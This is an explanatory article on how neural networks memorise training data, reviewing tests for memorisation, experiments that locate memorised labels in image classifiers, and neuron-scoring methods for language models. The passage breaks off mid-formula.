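# Where neural networks hold memorised content, and why frequent parameter updates weaken it

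## What counts as memorised, and what a parameter update does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training runs examples through the network and changes the weights a little at a time, until the outputs match the ones in the examples. Most of what a network learns this way is general, so it can label photographs or continue sentences that were not among the examples. But a network may also return the label of one odd photograph, or a paragraph from one web page, only because that item was in its training data. Researchers call this memorisation. It is not obvious whether this ability sits in a few identifiable parts of the network, or why further training on other material weakens it.

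Neural networks can memorise a large amount of data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on randomly labelled photographs. One network learned every training label in a ten-class dataset, but scored only 9.78% on new photographs, about what guessing gives. Another network, trained on ImageNet, learned 95.2% of about a million random labels across 1,000 categories. Random labels follow no pattern, so the networks must have memorised them.

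Researchers have not agreed on a definition of memorisation. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven, some of which contradict each other. The working idea behind the experiments on location and forgetting is that a training example is memorised if the network's correct output for it depends on that example having been in the training data. "Correct" here means the output given in the training data, even if that was a mistake. Experimenters test for this dependence in three main ways.

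### Wrong labels, leave-one-out and extractability

The test for memorisation that needs the least computation is to plant wrong labels in the training data, which takes only one training run. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, changed the labels of 10% of their training images to a random incorrect class. If a photograph of a frog is labelled "truck", the other photographs don't support that label, so a network that predicts it has almost certainly memorised it. The experimenter also knows beforehand which examples to watch. But the test covers only the planted errors, so it misses unusual photographs with correct labels, which the network may also need to memorise.

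The leave-one-out definition handles both kinds. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of example i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

Here S is the training set, A the training procedure, xᵢ the input, yᵢ its label and h the resulting network. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the initial weights. Suppose 98 of 100 networks trained on a photograph output its label, and 5 of 100 trained without it do. The score is then 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5.

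Applying the definition directly to a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated memorisation with far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of mislabelled pictures and atypical but correctly labelled ones. Removing them from the training data lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing as many examples at random, so memorisation can help a network classify new images. Feldman's explanation is that when a learner has only one example of a rare kind, it has no way to distinguish a kind that will appear again from a fluke, and does best by memorising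 both.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same subtraction to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Instead of checking whether the model gives the right label, they measured the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) it predicts correctly. This took 400 training runs per dataset even with small models, so studies of large language models mostly use other measures.

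*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when given k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable. Carlini and colleagues required 50 matching tokens. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used 32 tokens each for the prompt and the continuation, and many later studies reuse its data.

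The test is simple to run, but it errs in both directions. It can miss memorised text when the context is short. The largest model that Carlini and colleagues tested reproduced 33% of their test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. They had deliberately over-sampled repeated text, so these are not rates for the whole training set. The all-or-nothing match is also brittle. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that earlier work had listed as extractable, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

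Defining memorisation as extractability also counts text that was merely predictable, which is why *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) argues against that definition. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this problem using Wikipedia passages from before and after a model's training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the later passages, was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Long matches are therefore decent evidence of memorisation by themselves, but short ones need a comparison with unseen text.

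The same comparison shows that memorised text is not always extractable. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and from a newer novel by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than anything comparable in the newer novel, but the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. So a drop in verbatim recall does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the content.

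### A mislabelled photograph, a famous quotation and a counting sequence

| Case | Wrong-label test | Leave-one-out | Extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a frog labelled "truck" | Memorised | Score near 1 | Does not apply |
| Famous quotation with thousands of copies | Does not apply | Score near 0 | Extractable |
| Counting sequence | Does not apply | Score near 0 | Extractable |

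The photograph is the easy case because the two applicable tests can give different results only if the picture is so ambiguous that a network trained without it would mislabel it.

The quotation is harder to classify, because removing one copy changes almost nothing when thousands remain. Its leave-one-out score is therefore close to zero, even though the model has clearly memorised it. One would have to remove every copy at once to get a sensible score. Zhang, Ippolito and their co-authors saw this effect in news articles with near-duplicates, where the number of near-duplicates and the score had a correlation of −0.39. Extractability classes the quotation as memorised, as expected, but not every way of eliciting a text is good evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that searched for a short prompt to make a model produce the ice-hockey player Wayne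 Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search succeeded, but it also succeeded for a sentence that a basketball player spoke in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

A counting sequence such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" is classified in the same two ways as the quotation, but for a different reason. A model that has learned to count can continue the sequence even if it wasn't in the training data. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving their prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a similar-sized model trained on the texts the prompts came from, and the ones it completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. The check works well for counting but less well for famous quotations, which may also have been in GPT-2's training data.

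### Recited and recollected sequences

Because the number of copies matters so much, researchers sort memorised text by it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this for Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. It calls a memorised sequence *recited* if it occurs more than five times in that data and *recollected* if it occurs up to five times. It puts counting runs and simple repetitions in a separate category, *reconstructed*. Recited text includes Bible verses, software licences and web-page boilerplate, and it makes up most of what the models reproduce. As models get larger, recollected text grows faster than memorised text overall, rising from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, which has 12 billion parameters.

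The threshold of five copies is a convention with some evidence behind it. Prashanth and colleagues chose it because that is where the probability a model gives to a text best separates memorised from unmemorised sequences, and they report that copies beyond five hardly matter. Carlini and colleagues, however, found that extractability rose steadily between 2 and 900 copies. The difference may come from method, as Prashanth and colleagues estimated the effect of copies alongside several related factors. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tested thresholds of 5, 50 and 1,000 copies, and 5 scored best when the groupings were otherwise identical.

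The count behind "rare" covers only exact copies. Many recollected sequences are legal or liturgical texts that differ slightly from common ones, so some may be variants of text that appeared often in the training data.

### Neurons, layers and attention heads

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same input and pass their activations on. In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, a small filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a channel. Maini and colleagues treat one channel as one neuron.

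Language models today are mostly transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their repeating unit as an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both add their results to a running list of numbers kept for each token. An attention head, one of several in each attention layer, looks back over the earlier tokens, gives each a share of influence and brings a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. The MLP then works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

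MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Each n is the activation of one neuron, and each w is that neuron's fixed set of outgoing weights. On a common reading, the incoming weights detect a pattern and the outgoing weights hold what the neuron contributes when the pattern appears. Experimenters call switching off a neuron ablation. Setting n₂ to zero, for example, removes one term from the formula and leaves the other terms of that layer unchanged.

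### From loss to update

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For text, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every update would take far too long, so training averages it over a small group of examples, called a batch. Each appearance of an example in a batch is one exposure.

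Plain gradient descent then moves every weight against its gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.2. That is one optimiser step, or update. Maini and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, with 512 images per batch and 50 passes through the data.

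Language models generally use Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects for this by using m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The usual settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero.

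Dividing by √v̂ largely cancels out the size of the gradient. At the first step, m̂ is g and √v̂ is the absolute value of g, so the weight moves by about 0.001 whether its gradient was 0.002 or 200. Later moves are smaller when successive gradients point in opposite directions. The main exception is a weight whose gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero, which can move by about three times the learning rate. Many language models are trained with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

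Under Adam, then, the learning rate and the number of updates roughly limit how far the weights can travel. The number of updates depends on the batch size. Pythia's batches held about 2 million tokens, and for 2 billion tokens of text the arithmetic is:

2 billion ÷ 2 million = 1,000 updates; 2 billion ÷ 1 million = 2,000 updates.

Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates for the same data. Whether the weights also move further depends on the learning rate, which practitioners often change together with the batch size; *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends raising it when batches grow much larger. A comparison of update frequencies therefore has to track both the number of updates and how far the weights move. Each update is calculated to reduce the loss only on its own batch, apart from what Adam's averages carry over from recent batches. It changes weights that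 also produce the outputs for every earlier example, and neither update rule protects those outputs.

### Why location matters

Memorisation causes privacy problems when a model reproduces a phone number that appeared a few times in its training data, and copyright problems when it reproduces a much-copied passage from a popular book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, so neither problem is negligible. The sure way to remove memorised content is to delete it from the data and retrain from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. If the content sits in a handful of neurons, as Maini and colleagues report for image classifiers, a developer could instead switch those off and keep the rest of the model.

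## Evidence from image classifiers: a few neurons spread over many layers

The idea that a memorised example depends on a handful of neurons comes from experiments that Maini and colleagues ran on small image classifiers in 2023. They were testing the older view that networks memorise in their last layers, mostly using networks trained with wrong labels on 10% of the images. Their results are good evidence against that view, at least for the networks they trained. They propose instead that a memorised label typically depends on about five neurons in various layers. This claim is harder to assess, because a label can be easy to disrupt even if the network does not store it compactly.

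### The last-layers hypothesis

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a network needs to reach its answer. At each layer, they compared an image's activations with those of the training images and took a vote among the 30 most similar images. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. Prediction depth tended to be low for typical images and high for mislabelled or confusing ones. When they randomised 40% of the labels in one dataset, the early layers' votes for mislabelled images tended to match the original classes, and only later layers' votes matched the assigned labels.

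Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached the same conclusion using a different method. They shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained networks until they had memorised the shuffled labels. In the later layers, images with the same shuffled label had become easy to separate from the rest, while the early layers still grouped images by their true class. Stephenson and colleagues then reset the weights of the last convolutional layer to their values from earlier in training and left the other layers unchanged. Accuracy on new images recovered to more than 90% of its highest level before overfitting.

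Prediction depth shows where the answer becomes readable, but the network may have memorised it elsewhere. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so many small contributions could add up and make the answer readable only near the end. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of build-up in networks that learn from photographs without labels, using a leave-one-out comparison to score memorisation. In a network with eight convolutional layers, the score rose steadily from 0.091 after the first to 0.308 after the eighth. Each convolutional layer after the first added between 0.027 and 0.034, so the late layers contributed hardly more than the early ones.

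It is unclear how far this applies to classifiers. When Wang and colleagues trained a similar network with labels, most neurons in its later layers responded more to whole classes than to single images. Still, a measure that accumulates from layer to layer can't show where memorisation happens, which requires changing a layer and seeing what the network loses.

### Gradient accounting

Maini and colleagues mostly used ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They repeated much of the work with a larger convolutional network, a small vision transformer and two datasets of digits, MNIST and SVHN.

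In every epoch (one pass through the training data), they first computed each layer's gradient separately for the clean and the mislabelled images. They then compared the norms, which measure the gradient's overall size across all the layer's weights. If memorisation happened in the last layers, the mislabelled images should have contributed an unusually large share of the gradient there.

No layer stood out in this way. In every layer, the 10% of images with wrong labels contributed about as much gradient norm as the other 90%, or roughly ten times as much per image. When only 1% of images had wrong labels, they still contributed only slightly less than the clean images. Maini and colleagues suggest that clean images of one class push the weights in similar directions, so each needs to contribute little, whereas a mislabelled image has to move the weights by itself.

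The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). While the network was learning the wrong labels, the similarity between the gradients was below −0.75 in every layer most of the time. An update that helps the network fit the wrong labels therefore tends to make it worse on the clean images, and vice versa.

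However, part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The full gradient is the sum of the gradients from the clean and the mislabelled examples. It approaches zero as training approaches a minimum of the loss, and two vectors that sum to zero must have equal norms and opposite directions. At an exact minimum, splitting the photographs by background colour would give the same result. Maini and colleagues did observe that the full gradient was much smaller than either part. The equal norms are therefore a poor measure of how much of the network stores the wrong labels.

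Gradient measurements are also compatible with both views about location, because a gradient shows how training changes the weights but not which weights the finished network needs. Stephenson and colleagues had already found that correctly and wrongly labelled images contribute similar gradients late in training, and that gradients do not vanish in the early layers, yet they concluded that memorisation happens in the late layers.

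### Rewinding and retraining one layer at a time

Maini and colleagues used layer rewinding to test how much a trained network depends on the later training of each layer. They saved the weights after every epoch, then returned one layer of the finished network (or one block of layers in the larger networks) to its weights from an earlier epoch and left the rest unchanged. Rewinding the last layers made little difference to accuracy on the mislabelled images, even when the restored weights came from before the network had learned most of the wrong labels.

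Which other layers mattered depended on the network and the data. In the larger convolutional network, ResNet-50, the third block was the most important on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The fourth is the last of ResNet-50's main blocks, so late layers can matter. This dependence on the network and data may be why Stephenson and colleagues got such a different result when they rewound a late layer. They used another architecture, ten times as many classes and up to 1,000 epochs of training instead of 50. They also reported the recovery of accuracy on new images rather than the loss of the wrong labels.

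Rewinding has two weaknesses as a test. First, the layers that mattered for mislabelled images were largely the ones that mattered for clean images too, so the effect of rewinding them is weak evidence about memorisation in particular. Second, Stephenson and colleagues found that the weights of late layers settle sooner than those of early ones. If so, rewinding a late layer may do little simply because its weights were already close to their final values.

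Layer retraining avoids the problem of speed. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial random weights, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabelled images still returned to nearly 100%. Every frog used to retrain the layer was labelled "frog", but the network again labelled the mislabelled frog "truck".

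The other layers must therefore contain enough information to produce the wrong label. For example, the frozen layers before a late layer may already give the mislabelled frog activations like those of a truck. If so, a late layer that learns to recognise real trucks will also classify this frog as a truck.

If the wrong labels come back when a layer is retrained, the layer was redundant for memorising them, but their failure to come back doesn't show that the layer was needed. Many different settings of its weights fit the clean images equally well, and retraining may end at one that doesn't suit the rest of the memorised computation. When the fifth layer of the MNIST network was retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% but finished below 10%, so training moved past a setting that recovered most of the wrong labels. On their project page, Maini and colleagues nevertheless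 describe layers 4 and 5 as "more important for memorization" because these layers did not recover fully, which their experiment does not support.

### The search for critical neurons

If no particular layer holds the wrong labels, a small set of neurons in different layers still might. To look for one, Maini and colleagues switched off neurons one by one until the network changed its answer for a chosen image. At each step they picked the neuron j in layer l with the highest value of

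[ ∇θₗ ( ℓ(F̄(xᵢ), yᵢ) − (1/n) L(S, F̄) ) ]ⱼ

Here ℓ is the loss on the chosen image xᵢ with its training label yᵢ, and L/n is the average loss over the training set S, estimated from a random batch. F̄ is the network with its output averaged over five copies of the input, each with different random noise. The subtraction favours neurons that matter for this image but little for the others.

The formula doesn't specify how to combine the gradients of many weights into one score for a channel. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024), which used the same search, describes the score as each weight multiplied by its gradient, with the magnitudes summed over the channel. The product is a natural choice because it estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. If a weight is 0.5 and its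 gradient is −2, setting it to zero raises the loss by roughly 1.

After switching off the chosen neuron, Maini and colleagues recomputed the scores and picked the next one. They stopped when the network no longer gave the label from the training data. For the frog labelled "truck", any answer except "truck" ended the search. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can often flip a classifier's answer, and a gradient-based search might exploit this weakness instead of finding neurons that matter for the image. They averaged over noisy copies of the image to make that harder.

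They ran the search on 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images and averaged the number of removed neurons for each image over 30 training runs. A mislabelled image needed 5.1 removals on average, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. Fewer than 10 removals were enough for more than 90% of the memorised images. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also left accuracy on the remaining training images about 10 points higher than removing those for a clean image. The critical neurons were spread over several layers, with a similar distribution for both groups.

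This greedy search takes the best single step each time, so it can miss a smaller set of neurons that only works in combination. The counts are therefore upper limits on the number of neurons needed to change the answer. Each neuron here is a whole channel. In a convolutional layer with 256 input channels and three-by-three filters, one channel has 2,304 weights, so five channels have more than 11,000.

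Averaging over 30 runs makes the count more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the same neurons matter in each run. The important neurons probably vary between runs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have memorised the same random labels still give substantially different answers on new images, so different runs arrive at different solutions.

The number of critical neurons can also be used to detect wrong labels. Its AUC was 0.89, meaning that a random mislabelled image needed fewer removals than a random clean one about 89% of the time. Two simpler methods, based on how late a network learns an example and how quickly it forgets it, scored 0.87 and 0.93. The count therefore detects wrong labels about as well as measures that have nothing to do with location.

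### Atypical images with correct labels

Maini and colleagues repeated the three experiments on layers with atypical images, this time without adding wrong labels. Using an existing estimate, they selected images that networks classify correctly less than half the time when those images are missing from the training data. This gave them roughly 1,000 to 5,000 images per dataset.

The results were similar for atypical images, which contributed about as much gradient norm as the far more numerous typical ones. Rewinding again did not identify a single layer responsible for memorisation. Every layer could recover the atypical images after being retrained on only typical ones, which was not true of the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues conclude that networks spread the memorisation of atypical images even more widely.

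The retraining result has a simpler explanation. An ostrich is an unusual bird, but it has feathers and a beak like ordinary birds, so a layer that learns from ordinary birds may help the network recognise it without any memorised information. Learning from ordinary images doesn't help the network label a frog as a truck. Maini and colleagues also report no critical-neuron search for atypical images, so the figure of five neurons comes entirely from mislabelled ones.

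### Whether a low count means compact storage

The argument from these experiments to their conclusion has four premises:

1. A network that gives an image its random wrong label has memorised that label.
2. If the last layers held the memorised labels, the network would lose them when one of those layers is reset and retrained on clean images.
3. The network keeps the labels when most layers, including the last few, are reset and retrained in this way.
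4. If switching off a few neurons changes the answer for one image and leaves most other answers alone, those neurons hold what the network memorised about the image.

The premise about wrong labels is safe, and the retraining results are clear for ResNet-9, but they do not quite show that the last layers are unimportant. Two late layers might each hold enough to produce the wrong label, in which case resetting only one of them would not remove it. The results of rewinding whole blocks in the larger networks make this less likely, as does the spread of critical neurons across many layers. Together, the experiments make it hard to maintain that networks in general memorise in their last layers.

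The inference from a few critical neurons to compact storage is much weaker, because a low count may only show that the network narrowly preferred its answer. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. "Margin" can mean either the gap between the top two scores or the smallest change to the image that would alter the answer. Suppose a clean frog image scores 8 points higher as "frog" than as any other class, while a mislabelled one scores only 2.5 points higher as "truck" than as "frog". If removing a neuron reduces either lead by half a point, it takes 16 removals to erase the clean image's lead and 5 to erase the mislabelled one's. The example is invented, but its counts are very close to the measured averages, even though both answers depend equally on each neuron.

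Mislabelled images do have narrow margins. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the same share that Maini and colleagues used. For a sample of the training images, they estimated the margin by searching for the nearest point at which the network's output changes to a different class. Margins were significantly smaller for mislabelled images than for clean ones, probably because a mislabelled image lies close to clean images with a different label. Baldock and colleagues found that test images also tended to have smaller margins when the network's prediction settled later. The correlation was −0.70 when they measured margins in the network's output scores and −0.69 when they measured them by changes to the image. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) uses small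 margins during training to detect wrong labels, so the AUC of 0.89 is no evidence for compact storage either.

The precautions in the search do not remove this problem. Adding noise to the input makes a flip less likely to come from a quirk of particular pixels, but it doesn't give clean and mislabelled images equal margins. Removing 5 channels instead of 16 could also explain the smaller damage to other images.

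A fairer comparison would match mislabelled images with clean ones that have the same margin. A second test would find the five critical neurons, leave them switched on, and repeat the search with them excluded. If five other neurons flip the answer just as easily, the original five were not where the network stored the label. Maini and colleagues report neither test, so for now the count is best read as a measure of how easily one can disrupt a memorised label.

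Even if five neurons do hold a label, the network cannot reserve them for that label. Ten per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images. If each of these images needed five neurons, each channel in a 2,000-channel network would be used for an average of 12 or 13 memorised images, as well as for general classification.

This sharing helps explain an older result that seems to contradict the new one. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues switched off randomly chosen neurons in networks trained with different proportions of random labels. Networks trained with more random labels generally lost their training accuracy after fewer neurons were switched off, which Morcos and colleagues took as a sign that memorising uses more of a network's neurons. Both findings can be true, because each wrong label may depend on a few neurons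 while thousands of wrong labels together depend on most of the network.

### Redundant layers and fragile answers

Two of the 2023 experiments also appear to conflict. Retraining suggests that a network can lose a whole layer and still retain the information needed to produce the wrong labels, while the critical-neuron search suggests that it can't produce them after losing five neurons. However, the network can adapt to the damage only in the retraining experiment. There, the new layer has 20 epochs to adjust to the frozen layers and can rebuild the missing step from the information they still carry. After ablation, the remaining neurons work as before but no longer receive some of the signals they relied on.

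In a hypothetical example, five layers each add one point to the "truck" score of the mislabelled frog, and its general appearance adds four points to "frog", so "truck" wins by five to four. Switching off the neurons behind two of the "truck" points flips the answer, even though the other three points remain. If a replacement layer then learns to pass on the truck-like signals from the other layers, "truck" can win again. The wrong label is therefore redundant enough for the network to restore it, but still fragile because its lead is so small.

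The two methods also damage the network differently. The search covers the entire network and picks the neurons whose removal most harms the prediction for this one image. Rewinding replaces a layer with a version from earlier in training, which may still do much of the layer's normal work. Rewinding a late layer can therefore do less harm to a memorised label than removing a few well-chosen channels.

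Morcos and colleagues also found redundancy and fragility together in small networks trained on random labels with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at every training step. These networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of ablated neurons reached the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster than in networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network makes only as many copies of a memorised label as dropout requires.

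### Later tests

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared the two views about location by using each to choose which weights to change when making a network forget part of its training data. One strategy changed only the last layers, and another changed the critical channels from Maini and colleagues' search. As a control, they tried changing the first layers. Choosing layers by their position either made the network forget too little or reduced its general accuracy too much. This counts against the last-layers view as a practical guide. It is less direct evidence about memorisation, because the images to forget were chosen at random from two classes, and a network does not need to memorise most of those.

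A larger experiment suggests that layers at both ends of the network hold memorised content. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, again with 10% of the labels wrong. They then removed directions, which are patterns of change across all the weights of a layer, rather than neurons. They kept only the directions with the strongest average effect on the loss across many images.

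After edits to only the first and last MLP layers, the network reproduced 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled training images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently kept most of what it needed to recognise the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. This kind of competition would produce narrow margins.

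Removing directions from two layers was enough to suppress the wrong labels, but other layers may also have stored them, just as five critical neurons need not contain a whole label. Merullo and colleagues think memorisation is probably highly distributed. Each direction they removed involves all the neurons in a layer, so their result does not support the idea that a few neurons hold the memorised labels.

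## How the neurons are found, and how the methods are tested

The greedy search that Maini and colleagues ran on image classifiers is one of several ways to look for the neurons behind a memorised example. In language models, most methods score every neuron for one memorised sequence and select those with the highest scores. The methods differ in what the score measures, and they can select different neurons even in a network that has only three.

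Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five such methods. They split each memorised sequence into a prefix p, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix s of T tokens, which the model should reproduce. Three of the five scores use the model's average loss on the suffix:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(sₜ | p, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Chang and colleagues scored only MLP neurons because earlier work suggested that MLPs store most of a model's knowledge. Their results therefore can't show whether attention heads also hold memorised text.

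### Ablating one neuron at a time

The most direct method, which Chang and colleagues call Zero-Out, ablates each neuron in turn and records how much the loss rises:

score(i) = L with neuron i ablated − L

If the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the neuron's score is 0.03. The score is exact, but computing it requires a separate run for every neuron. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 MLP neurons (16,384 in each of 32 layers), and scoring them all for one sequence took about 8.5 hours on one graphics card.

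Zero-Out misses neurons that can replace each other, because it never ablates two at once. Testing all pairs would find them, but would take about 250 years per sequence at the same speed.

### Activation size

The cheapest method scores a neuron by the size of its contribution to the MLP's output:

score(i) = (1/T) Σₜ |nᵢ,ₜ| · ‖wᵢ‖

Here nᵢ,ₜ is the neuron's activation when the model predicts token t, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of its outgoing weight vector. All neurons can be scored in a single run of the model, which took about 0.3 seconds on Pythia-6.9B.

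Some neurons respond strongly to almost any text, so a neuron can make a large contribution without being relevant to a particular fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) saw this in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, when they selected neurons for particular facts by activation alone. These neurons' activation averaged 2.47 on text that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random text, so they were hardly specific to the fact.

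Comparing each activation with its usual value helps with this. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one person or place. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured how many standard deviations each activation lay from the neuron's average on generic prompts. Calling that number z, they scored neurons by

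score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72. One with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 scores only 12, because it responds to some prompts much more than to others. This score works for a person, because many different prompts can mention them, but it is harder to apply to a passage that the model has memorised in one exact wording.

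### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for the few neurons that, on their account, express a particular fact. To find them, they set a neuron's activation to zero, raised it to its normal value in 20 steps, and added up the gradients along the way. The exact formula is an integral:

score(i) = n̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αn̄ᵢ)/∂nᵢ dα

n̄ᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, and P is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value in brackets. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", P is the probability of "Dublin".

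If only this neuron changes, the integral equals P with the neuron on minus P with it off. For example, if the probability of "Dublin" is 0.9 with the neuron on and 0.3 with it off, the score is 0.6. The formula as written is therefore equivalent to Zero-Out with probability in place of loss, and it misses the same neurons.

Chang and colleagues used a different version, which scales all the activations in a layer together:

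score(i) = nᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αn)/∂nᵢ dα

Here n without an index stands for the activations of the whole layer. The scores in a layer now add up to the change in probability when the layer goes from zero to its normal state. One gradient computation covers every neuron in the layer, which cut the time on Pythia-6.9B to 43 minutes. This version can detect neurons that can substitute for each other within a layer. But a substitute in another layer stays active throughout and hides the neuron's importance.

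A neuron may also score highly because it handles grammar rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They adjusted the filter until the average for each relation (such as "capital of") was between two and five, so the low number is not evidence that a fact is stored in only a few neurons.

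Switching the neurons off gives better evidence. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for a similar number of neurons chosen by activation. Integrated gradients had therefore found neurons that mattered more to the answer, but without them the correct answer still had about 71% of its original probability.

### Learned masks

Two of the methods that Chang and colleagues tested come from network pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing the parts they need least. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number m between 0 and 1, and trains these numbers together. The simpler method, Slimming, minimises

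L(m) + λ Σᵢ |mᵢ|

L(m) is the loss on the memorised suffix with the mask in place. Every m starts at 1, and the second term pushes it towards zero with a strength set by λ. A neuron's score is its final m, which stays high only if lowering it would raise the loss too much.

Slimming often ends with values such as 0.4, although an ablation can only leave a neuron on or switch it off. Hard Concrete pushes the values towards 0 and 1 by making each neuron's mask partly random during training. It draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes

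m̂ᵢ = σ( [log(u / (1 − u)) + log mᵢ] / β )

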